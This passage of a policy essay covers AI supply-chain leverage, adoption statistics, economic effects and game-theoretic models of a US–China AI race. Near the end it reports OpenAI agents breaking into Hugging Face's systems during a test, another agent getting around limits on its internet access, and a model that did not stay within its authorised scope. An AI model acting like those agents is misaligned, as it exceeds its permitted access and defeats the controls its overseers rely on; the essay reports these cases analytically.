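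No other country could replace Taiwan's output of advanced chips within a few years. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and political support against China. If Taiwan threatened to withhold chips from American companies, it would risk losing the protection it needs most, so few officials in Washington would believe the threat.

AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The American company Micron also makes this memory but could not quickly replace both. This gives South Korea leverage over the United States, but an embargo would put at risk the American military presence in South Korea and the country's access to a large export market.

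China has used a chokepoint more successfully. It refines most of the world's rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced much wider limits on exporting them. Within weeks, the Chinese and American governments agreed to suspend some of their restrictions on each other for a year. China could make this threat because its government controls the exports, buyers had no other large enough source, and China does not rely on the United States for its defence.

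Those conditions explain why minerals alone give most countries little power. Indonesia has nickel and copper, but other countries sell them too, so American companies could buy elsewhere, though perhaps at a higher price. Kazakhstan's cheap electricity attracts data centres, but other places also have cheap electricity. Such assets help a country win investment, but they are unlikely to stop Washington from restricting a model it considers dangerous.

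The June order is discouraging even for the countries with stronger leverage, because it covered Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese citizens like all other foreigners. Published accounts of how the order ended do not attribute its end to foreign pressure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). His letter said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Allied governments may have complained in private, but there is no public evidence that their supply-chain leverage shortened the restrictions.

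One weakness of this leverage is that it works slowly. An American company can switch off a model within hours. If ASML stopped shipping machines the same day, existing factories would keep making chips and American data centres would keep running those they had, so the shortage might take many months to reach an American AI company. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so chokepoints are better suited to deterring a long cut-off than a short one. They might also have more effect if several countries acted together, since Washington would find it harder to retaliate against the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea at once.

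Most countries have no chokepoint and cannot quickly create one. Winter-Levy and his colleagues trace Taiwan's position to investments in the early 1980s. A country that started today would need decades to build up the skill, a lot of capital, and some luck in choosing a product that AI companies will still need by the time the country can sell it.

Countries that control no chokepoint still have some influence as customers. American developers want foreign revenue, and part of the Trump administration wants the world to use American AI so that China does not set the rules. Every cut-off weakens that plan by giving buyers a reason to try Chinese models. But according to NDTV, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and White House adviser who favours wide release, admitted that his side was losing the argument within the administration. Officials who see a model mainly as a weapon will not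 worry much about lost sales.

### What would show that access is secure

A contract with an American developer cannot secure access by itself, because the developer must obey an export order even if doing so breaks its promises to customers. A country would also need a binding agreement with the American government. A serious agreement would cover current and future models, list the grounds on which Washington could suspend access, and require notice except in an emergency. It would also give the country's approved institutions the same treatment as American ones and provide for an independent body to settle disputes.

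American policy was still far from this in late 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* on 13 October that the administration had not published the resulting framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments, so allies could not plan around it.

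Publication would help, but even a well-written agreement proves little until the two governments fall out. The suspended deal with Britain suggests that Washington is willing to use technology agreements as leverage in unrelated disputes. A stronger test would be whether an ally's hospitals and cyber agencies could keep using the newest American models during a serious quarrel over tariffs or military spending. If Washington restricted another model on security grounds, another test would be whether approved institutions in Seoul or The Hague got it back on the same day as those in Chicago.

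## Who uses AI and who gains from it

A country gains little from secure access to AI if its people don't use it, and building the best models doesn't guarantee widespread use. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. That put the United States 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*.

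Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates led the ranking of AI use with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* puts Ireland, France and Norway just under 50 percent. None of these five countries has a company that builds frontier models. China was outside the top 25 a quarter earlier, when the country in 25th place had 30.2 percent.

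Microsoft partly attributes the American rank to size, since it is harder to bring AI tools to a huge workforce than to a small, highly digital one. A country can also rank high with few users. The United States has roughly 220 million people of working age, so if a third of them use AI, that is still more than six times the population of the Emirates.

### How far to trust the counts

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with usage data sent back by its software and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026) describes a stricter test of at least 90 minutes of use a month. If that is right, Microsoft's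 figures leave out many occasional users.

Microsoft sees less of what people do on phones and in other companies' apps, so its estimates are probably weakest where few people own a Windows computer. The company acknowledges that it does not yet count every new AI service. ETN reports that the next edition will cover more of them and that Microsoft expects China's rate to rise the most. China's current position is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people use AI less than Europeans do.

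Estimates of AI adoption can depend heavily on the method used, as Brazil shows. Microsoft put the country's adoption at 19.1 percent in early 2026, but in national data for 2025, 32 percent of Brazilian internet users said they had used generative AI, according to Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026). If about 85 percent of Brazilians are online, that is about 27 percent of the population, well above Microsoft's figure even though the data are older.

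Anthropic's Economic Index counts only conversations with Claude, the company's own model. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index can't correct Microsoft's figure for China, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. It also favours countries with many programmers, who use Claude heavily. But the two companies have different customers and different gaps in their data, and both find Singapore ahead of the United States and poor countries far behind.

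Microsoft sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in how governments read its ranking. It told British readers that their country "does not need to be a leader in model development to reap the benefits", advice that serves that interest but may still be right.

### Whether the gap between rich and poor countries is widening

Microsoft also compares the rate of AI use in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the rate in the Global South. The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio between the two rates has barely changed.

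| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that AI adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, based on gains of 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2 percent compared with 4.7 percent in the North.

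The South's rate rose by about 24 percent over roughly a year. At that pace it would reach the North's current level in a little under three years, but the North's rate would presumably have risen by then too. This looks more like a lasting delay than growing exclusion, though four readings from one company aren't enough to be sure.

Most AI users already live in the Global South. The world average usage rate of 18.8 percent implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so the South has roughly two-thirds of the users.

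### What holds poor countries back

The average for the South covers countries with very different rates of AI use. IT-Online reports that South Africa had a rate of 23.1 percent in early 2026 and ranked 46th of 147 economies. That rate was well above the world average. Ereli cites the UN agency UNDP for rates near 5 percent in many low-income countries and two-thirds or more in high-income ones. The low figure is plausible, but the high one fits the Emirates rather than rich countries in general, whose average in Microsoft's data is less than half that.

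Electricity and internet access explain much of the difference. In Microsoft's comparison, 98 percent of people in the North have electricity, 90 percent use the internet and 70 percent have basic digital skills. In the South the figures are 89, 66 and 48 percent. If we count only internet users, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI, and the ratio of North to South falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Among people with digital skills it falls to 1.2. The calculation is partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from differences in access and skills that existed before chatbots.

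Language accounts for some of the remaining gap in use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Models learn a language from examples, so they make more mistakes in languages with fewer examples. Using a model in these languages may also cost more, because developers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and software designed mainly around English tends to split words in other languages into more tokens. If a question takes three times as many tokens in Lao as in English, it costs three times as much to ask in Lao.

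This disadvantage can shrink quickly. On a common test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70 percent of questions correctly in English and 50 percent in Japanese in March 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Microsoft credits such improvements for some of the growth in AI adoption in Asia since the first half of 2025. Over that period, adoption rose by 43 percent in South Korea and 34 percent in Japan. The evidence is mostly that the improvements and the growth happened at about the same time, and the Japanese government was also promoting AI in those months.

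AI models also have enormous amounts of digital text in Japanese and Korean to learn from. Microsoft tracks progress with a multilingual test that covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. Adoption in Laos still grew by 31 percent over the same period, so people evidently use imperfect tools when they find them useful.

People in poorer countries use AI relatively more for study and learning new skills, while users in rich countries more often look for information, plan purchases or ask for advice. Adoption rates don't measure how much each user gains. A student in Lilongwe with few textbooks may gain more from an hour with a chatbot than a shopper in Oslo does.

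Competition between American and Chinese companies has probably helped more people use AI. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) describes how the cheap assistant that DeepSeek launched in January 2025 rapidly increased AI use around the world. Low prices matter a great deal to people who have a phone and very little money, though they don't help people without electricity.

### Where the money goes

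Suppose an insurer in Spain pays €100 a month for an assistant that reads claims. The software company in Madrid that sells it keeps €50 and pays the other €50 to an American model developer. The developer keeps €20 and pays €30 to a cloud company, which spends half of that on chips. The chip designer then pays a factory in Taiwan and a memory maker in South Korea. If the assistant saves the insurer €300 of staff time a month, the insurer is €200 better off, twice what all the sellers together receive.

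The actual proportions vary by product, and the insurer gains nothing if it can't use the time it saves. But a country can import nearly everything in this chain and still benefit overall because, although its trade balance would look bad, its companies would be more productive.

How much each seller gains depends largely on how easily buyers could go elsewhere. Ereli puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at an estimated 88 percent, and the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced chipmaking at more than 90 percent. Three American companies together have well over 60 percent of the cloud market. Sellers with such large shares can charge high prices, though these figures are a few years old.

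Model developers have less protection from cheaper competitors than cloud companies do. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, DeepSeek's V4 Flash performs close to Anthropic's best coding model, and DeepSeek charges about 28 cents for output that costs $25 elsewhere. If the software company in Madrid switched to such a model, it would still pay the cloud company €30, but most of the €20 that went to the American developer would stay in Spain, either as profit or as a lower price for the insurer.

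A few other countries earn a lot from the AI supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC reported revenue of about $122 billion for 2025, and the Dutch company ASML reported €32.7 billion in sales and €9.6 billion in profit. Both companies' totals include sales unrelated to AI. South Korea's earnings from the chain come mainly from memory chips made by SK Hynix and Samsung.

The headline figures overstate what the host country receives. ASML's profits belong to its shareholders, many of whom live outside the Netherlands, while the Dutch economy gets the wages, taxes and orders to local suppliers. Countries that supply AI hardware also depend on foreign companies' investment plans. If American companies halved their spending on data centres, orders for chipmaking machines and memory would fall well before AI use did in countries such as Spain.

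Poor countries mostly earn from stages of AI production where many other countries compete. For example, workers in Kenya label training data for AI developers, but a developer that finds Kenyan wages too high can hire in another country. That keeps pay low even when the finished model is very profitable.

### What AI has done to incomes so far, and what models predict

Nobody has yet measured an effect of AI on the income gap between countries. Even within rich countries, there is little evidence of its economic effects. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to appear in American productivity. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 percent did not use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. AI has affected some workers.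 Since late 2022, American employment has grown by about 2.5 percent overall but fallen by 5 percent in computer systems design and related services.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy come from models whose results depend heavily on a few assumptions. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks he assumes AI will profitably take over, about 4.6 percent, by the cost savings he assumes on those tasks, about 14.4 percent. Anthropic extrapolated from how people use Claude and estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, which compounds to almost 20 percent over a decade. The two forecasts use slightly different measures of productivity, but most of the difference comes from their assumptions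 about how many tasks AI will change and how much time it will save.

*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti and colleagues, projects that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. One reason is the mix of jobs. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade in markets. Low-income countries are also less prepared for AI and have less access to it. On the IMF's preparedness index, they average less than half the score of high-income countries, according to Ereli. The index measures infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, all of which rich countries already have more of, so a projection that relies on it will tend to show a widening gap.

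Under Acemoglu's method, whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries depends heavily on the assumed cost saving. Suppose AI takes over 5 percent of tasks in a rich country and 2 percent in a poor one, and cuts the cost of those tasks by 15 percent in both. The rich country gains 0.75 percent and the poor one 0.3 percent. Both are better off, but the gap between them grows. If the saving in the poor country is instead 40 percent, because AI does work there that would otherwise need a doctor or engineer the country doesn't have, its gain becomes 0.8 percent and the gap shrinks slightly. Nobody has good enough data from poor countries to know which case is closer to the truth.

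UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. It warns of divergence because countries in the region start from very unequal positions, so Singapore and Afghanistan, for example, would not share that growth evenly. The study covers only that region, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about Africa. The rivalry between the United States and China would widen the gap that UNDP and the IMF expect only if it kept poorer countries from getting chips or models they could otherwise use.

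### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine builds no frontier models, yet CEPA calls it the world's fastest adopter of AI on the battlefield. A Ukrainian pilot flies a small drone toward a target and marks it on the screen. Software on a cheap onboard chip then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way, so it can still hit the target if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The software only has to recognise and track an object, which a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model can do.

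CEPA claims that AI has raised the success rate of drone strikes "from as low as 20% to as high as 80%", but gives no source. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a similar estimate in March 2025, an increase from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Both estimates may well come from statements by Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and no public trial compares drones with and without AI against the same targets.

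The wording also compares the worst result without AI with the best result with it. Read literally, it means Ukraine would need 5 drones per hit without AI and 1.25 with it, a fourfold improvement. If typical hit rates were 40 percent without AI and 60 percent with it, the improvement would be only one and a half times. Pilots may also save the more expensive AI drones for targets they expect to hit. The guidance probably helps against jamming, since the drone doesn't need a radio link at the critical moment, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

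Ukraine has become a leader in using military AI while depending on both the United States and China for the hardware. In July 2025, Auterion, a company with offices in the United States and Germany, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine has also relied on China for many drone parts. Its experience is hard to copy because few countries have so many engineers working next to a front line, where they can test a change within days.

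### Where the dividing line runs

Everyday AI use separates rich countries from poor ones, rather than the United States and China from everyone else. The 25 economies with the highest adoption in early 2026 were all high-income, and 24 of them were neither the United States nor China. A better count of Chinese users could move China up the ranking, but it would not lower France or Singapore to Malawi's level.

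American companies take a large part of the income from selling AI, and a handful of suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also do well. Most other rich countries are customers, as poor countries are. Being a customer has done France little harm so far, because the most advanced models are only slightly better than the alternatives for everyday work. If that gap grew, a French accountant's productivity would depend on US export policy as well as on French broadband.

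## Whether the rivalry raises the risk from AI

A country without a frontier AI developer can still suffer when an American or Chinese developer makes a serious mistake. A model that helps a criminal design a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, could do as much damage in Lagos or Lima as in California. Many researchers fear that the rivalry between the United States and China makes such mistakes more likely.

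*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race raises the risk from AI because a developer can build AGI faster and more easily if it ignores safety. A race leaves less time for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and draws money and researchers away from it. The two governments would also find it harder to cooperate on that research. Officials might even accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

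### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

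Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, which the team values at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other two variables are the number of teams and how much they know about their own and one another's capabilities.

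Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's level of safety in equilibrium is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. The leader's safety level is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.15. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The second team therefore has nothing to gain from reducing its safety to overtake, but it would have something to gain if the leader were any more careful.

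With a lead of only 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 percent. Halving the enmity makes both races safer:

| Leader's lead | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.8 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

The model can only suggest which changes make a race more or less dangerous. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether a real lead of six months corresponds to 0.2 or 0.6 in the model.

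### More teams and more information

A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, which gives each team less reason to be careful, so adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, extra teams also tend to narrow the gap between the best two.

The result on information is more surprising. The table applies the paper's formulas at an enmity of 0.8. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

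| What teams know | Two teams, maximum 1 | Five teams, maximum 1 | Two teams, maximum 3 | Five teams, maximum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Only their own | 63% | 80% | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close cut corners to beat each other. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

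Extra teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 8, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.7 to 0.7 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### What later models change

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It adds a variable called decisiveness, which determines how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 10. Higher decisiveness usually means more risk, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

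Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because a state that learns it is far behind may give up instead of taking risks to catch up. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race for long-range missiles in the 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge increased the danger after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, because the two countries were close and the United States sped up its own programme. These few chosen examples help explain the model but cannot confirm it.

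Emery-Xu and his colleagues also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. This version fits AI better than a race with a single dangerous test at the end, because American and Chinese developers both keep training and releasing new models.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, argues that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If two states are bitter rivals and the follower is fairly capable, it may use a risky technology as a gamble. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. If the states are less hostile or the follower is weaker, it uses the technology only if it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by taking more risks with it.

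Secrecy causes a further problem when developers try to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the delay between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rivals can see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, so this problem already exists. Outside inspectors could help by shortening the delay. More information is a danger in Armstrong's model, but the teams in that model have no agreement to keep.

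### What the models imply about concentration

If these models are roughly right, the concentration that worries middle powers could make AI safer. Fewer developers would compete for the lead, and one with a large lead could be careful without losing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, a larger share of those resources goes into speed.

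It is less clear that the United States has the kind of lead that would make it careful. American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, but their best AI models are only about six months ahead. American officials may feel safe enough to slow down if they judge the lead by compute, but if they judge it by AI models, they may see a close contest between bitter rivals, which is very dangerous in Armstrong's model.

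Sovereign AI projects add to the danger only if they come close to the leader's capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, the second team has 0.7 and the enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If a third team enters with a capability of 0.1, the safety level stays the same because the leader's closest rival is still at 0.7. If the third team has 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls to about 0.13.

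A Korean or French project with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is therefore unlikely to start a more dangerous race. The $500 billion coalition that Leicht proposes might, because it aims to reach the frontier. Its supporters could reply that democratic allies would be less hostile to the United States than China is, and lower enmity makes a close race safer. Emery-Xu and his colleagues do not model a state's decision to enter a race, so their results don't show when such a project would be worth its risks.

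*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that might limit the number of racers. The follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A middle power could similarly give up frontier training in exchange for secure access to American models. But the June 2026 restrictions showed how quickly Washington can withdraw access, so a government would need more than a promise of access before giving up its own project.

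### Where the comparison with states fails

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their own level of safety. In AI, companies do most of the design and testing, and governments influence them through laws, funding and export rules. Even if a president wants to beat China, an engineer deciding whether to delay a release may be thinking about a rival company in the same city.

The model also has one prize and one winner, whereas American and Chinese developers compete in several areas at once, with no obvious end point, and second place can still be profitable. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a lead rarely lasts because knowledge spreads. DeepSeek, for example, released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first. If the follower learns from everything the leader releases, the leader speeds up its rival as well as itself and may gain little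 by rushing.

In the model, precautions make the winner's AI more likely to work, but they always put a team at a disadvantage in the race. In practice, they can help a company win buyers. A bank won't buy an assistant that leaks its customers' data, and an army doesn't want a drone that attacks its own side. Such buyers reward some kinds of safety even without an agreement between governments. They do much less to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm people other than the company's customers and its country's soldiers.

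Governments can also do things that Armstrong's teams cannot, such as sign treaties and inspect each other's facilities. A government might hate its rival so much that it would prefer a disaster to the rival's success, a case that Armstrong and his colleagues leave out.

### Whether military AI is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security disputes the idea of an AI arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's test, which is based on growth in military spending. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1 percent and said the contest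 is over which military can adopt the technology successfully.

This is a good objection to the phrase "arms race", but Scharre still sees risks in the competition. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival may feel forced to do the same, until battles move too fast for people to control. He compares this to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way.

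Scharre also expects militaries to skip tests when they are in a hurry. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because they were under pressure to meet a funding deadline. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case shows how haste causes accidents, but it is not evidence that foreign rivalry makes militaries rush.

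A small Pentagon budget for AI is also weaker evidence of restraint than it was in 2021. A company can now create a capability with military value, such as Mythos's skill at hacking, without any military spending.

### Whether talk of a race is itself a hazard

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists. It can encourage governments and companies to cut corners on safety and can make rivals less willing to talk. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that when one government invests more because it believes it is in a race, the other sees this as a threat and responds, and each response seems to confirm that the race is real.

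Emery-Xu and his colleagues use the history of the atomic bomb to show how a false belief about a rival can lead to real risks. The United States took some of its risks in developing the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this.

But American and Chinese officials can't end their competition by describing it differently. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears how China's military could use them, and it would probably keep restricting them even if every official stopped using the word "race". Race talk is probably most harmful when people use it in place of an argument. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. That slogan applies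 equally to rules that would slow American developers a lot and rules that would hardly slow them at all.

### Whether slowing down would help a less careful rival

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still oppose slowing down. They argue that if American developers paused, Chinese developers would take the lead and might be less careful. In October 2025, thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, then argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

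*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the argument in a formula. A state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's first multiplied by a number that measures the rivalry. If safety work slows progress, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both states keep safety to a minimum. However, this result depends on assuming that states care only about relative capability, because the formula has no term for a disaster.

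*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which no journal had reviewed as of May 2026, models two states that each either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. A simplified version shows how the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the states are equally capable, and that winning safely is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each adds its own 15 percent risk.

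| One state's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

If *C* is less than about 2.3, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If *C* is between about 2.3 and 2.8, each prefers to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race if it doesn't. Above about 2.8, pausing is better even if the rival races, because a second racer would add too much danger.

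Roussel and colleagues find these three situations in their full model, along with a fourth in which the leader pauses but the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. Critics of a pause fear this outcome, and they are right if Chinese leaders consider a catastrophe much less likely or less harmful than American leaders do.

The 15 percent risk is also only a rough figure based on surveys, in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In practice, leaders in Washington and Beijing act on the risk they believe in, which may be far lower.

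A pause might also help China less than the critics expect, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. The United States could spend two months of a six-month lead on testing and probably still be ahead. A pause of several years would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

None of these models shows whether Chinese developers really are less careful. Emery-Xu and his colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. But in their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, so fear of a careless rival can make a state less careful itself.

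### The evidence of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new policy in February 2026, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The change is good evidence that competition affects how a company plans for danger, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a less safe model.

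American officials have also put speed ahead of caution and cited the rivalry as the reason. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In September 2026, after some AI executives called for a slower pace, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

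The reasons officials give in such statements may not be the reasons they adopted their policies. An administration that dislikes regulation might reject AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson suspect that some companies likewise use the race as an excuse for neglecting safety.

OpenAI's pauses and delays are the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom on safety. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In August OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused more work on its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI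 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue in a close race, which Armstrong's model would not lead us to expect. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises, two firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. This may explain OpenAI's choices, since the Hugging Face attack may have persuaded the company that the risk was higher than it had thought. But OpenAI paused training only after its agents had caused trouble, and the first pause was short. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model.

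On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither measure, as announced, limits what AI systems anyone may build.

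The rivalry continued despite the dialogue. In November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and on 21 November Vashistha said the competition between Washington and Beijing was intensifying. Talks can still be useful under these conditions, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else.

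### Rivalry between companies and between states

Most of this evidence concerns companies, and their closest competitors are often American. Arbel and Tokson write that the leading developers change places in public rankings every month, while Chinese models are about six months behind. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that profit drives the leading companies' work and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. A developer that rushes a release to win customers from another American company would have the same reason to rush if relations with China were friendly.

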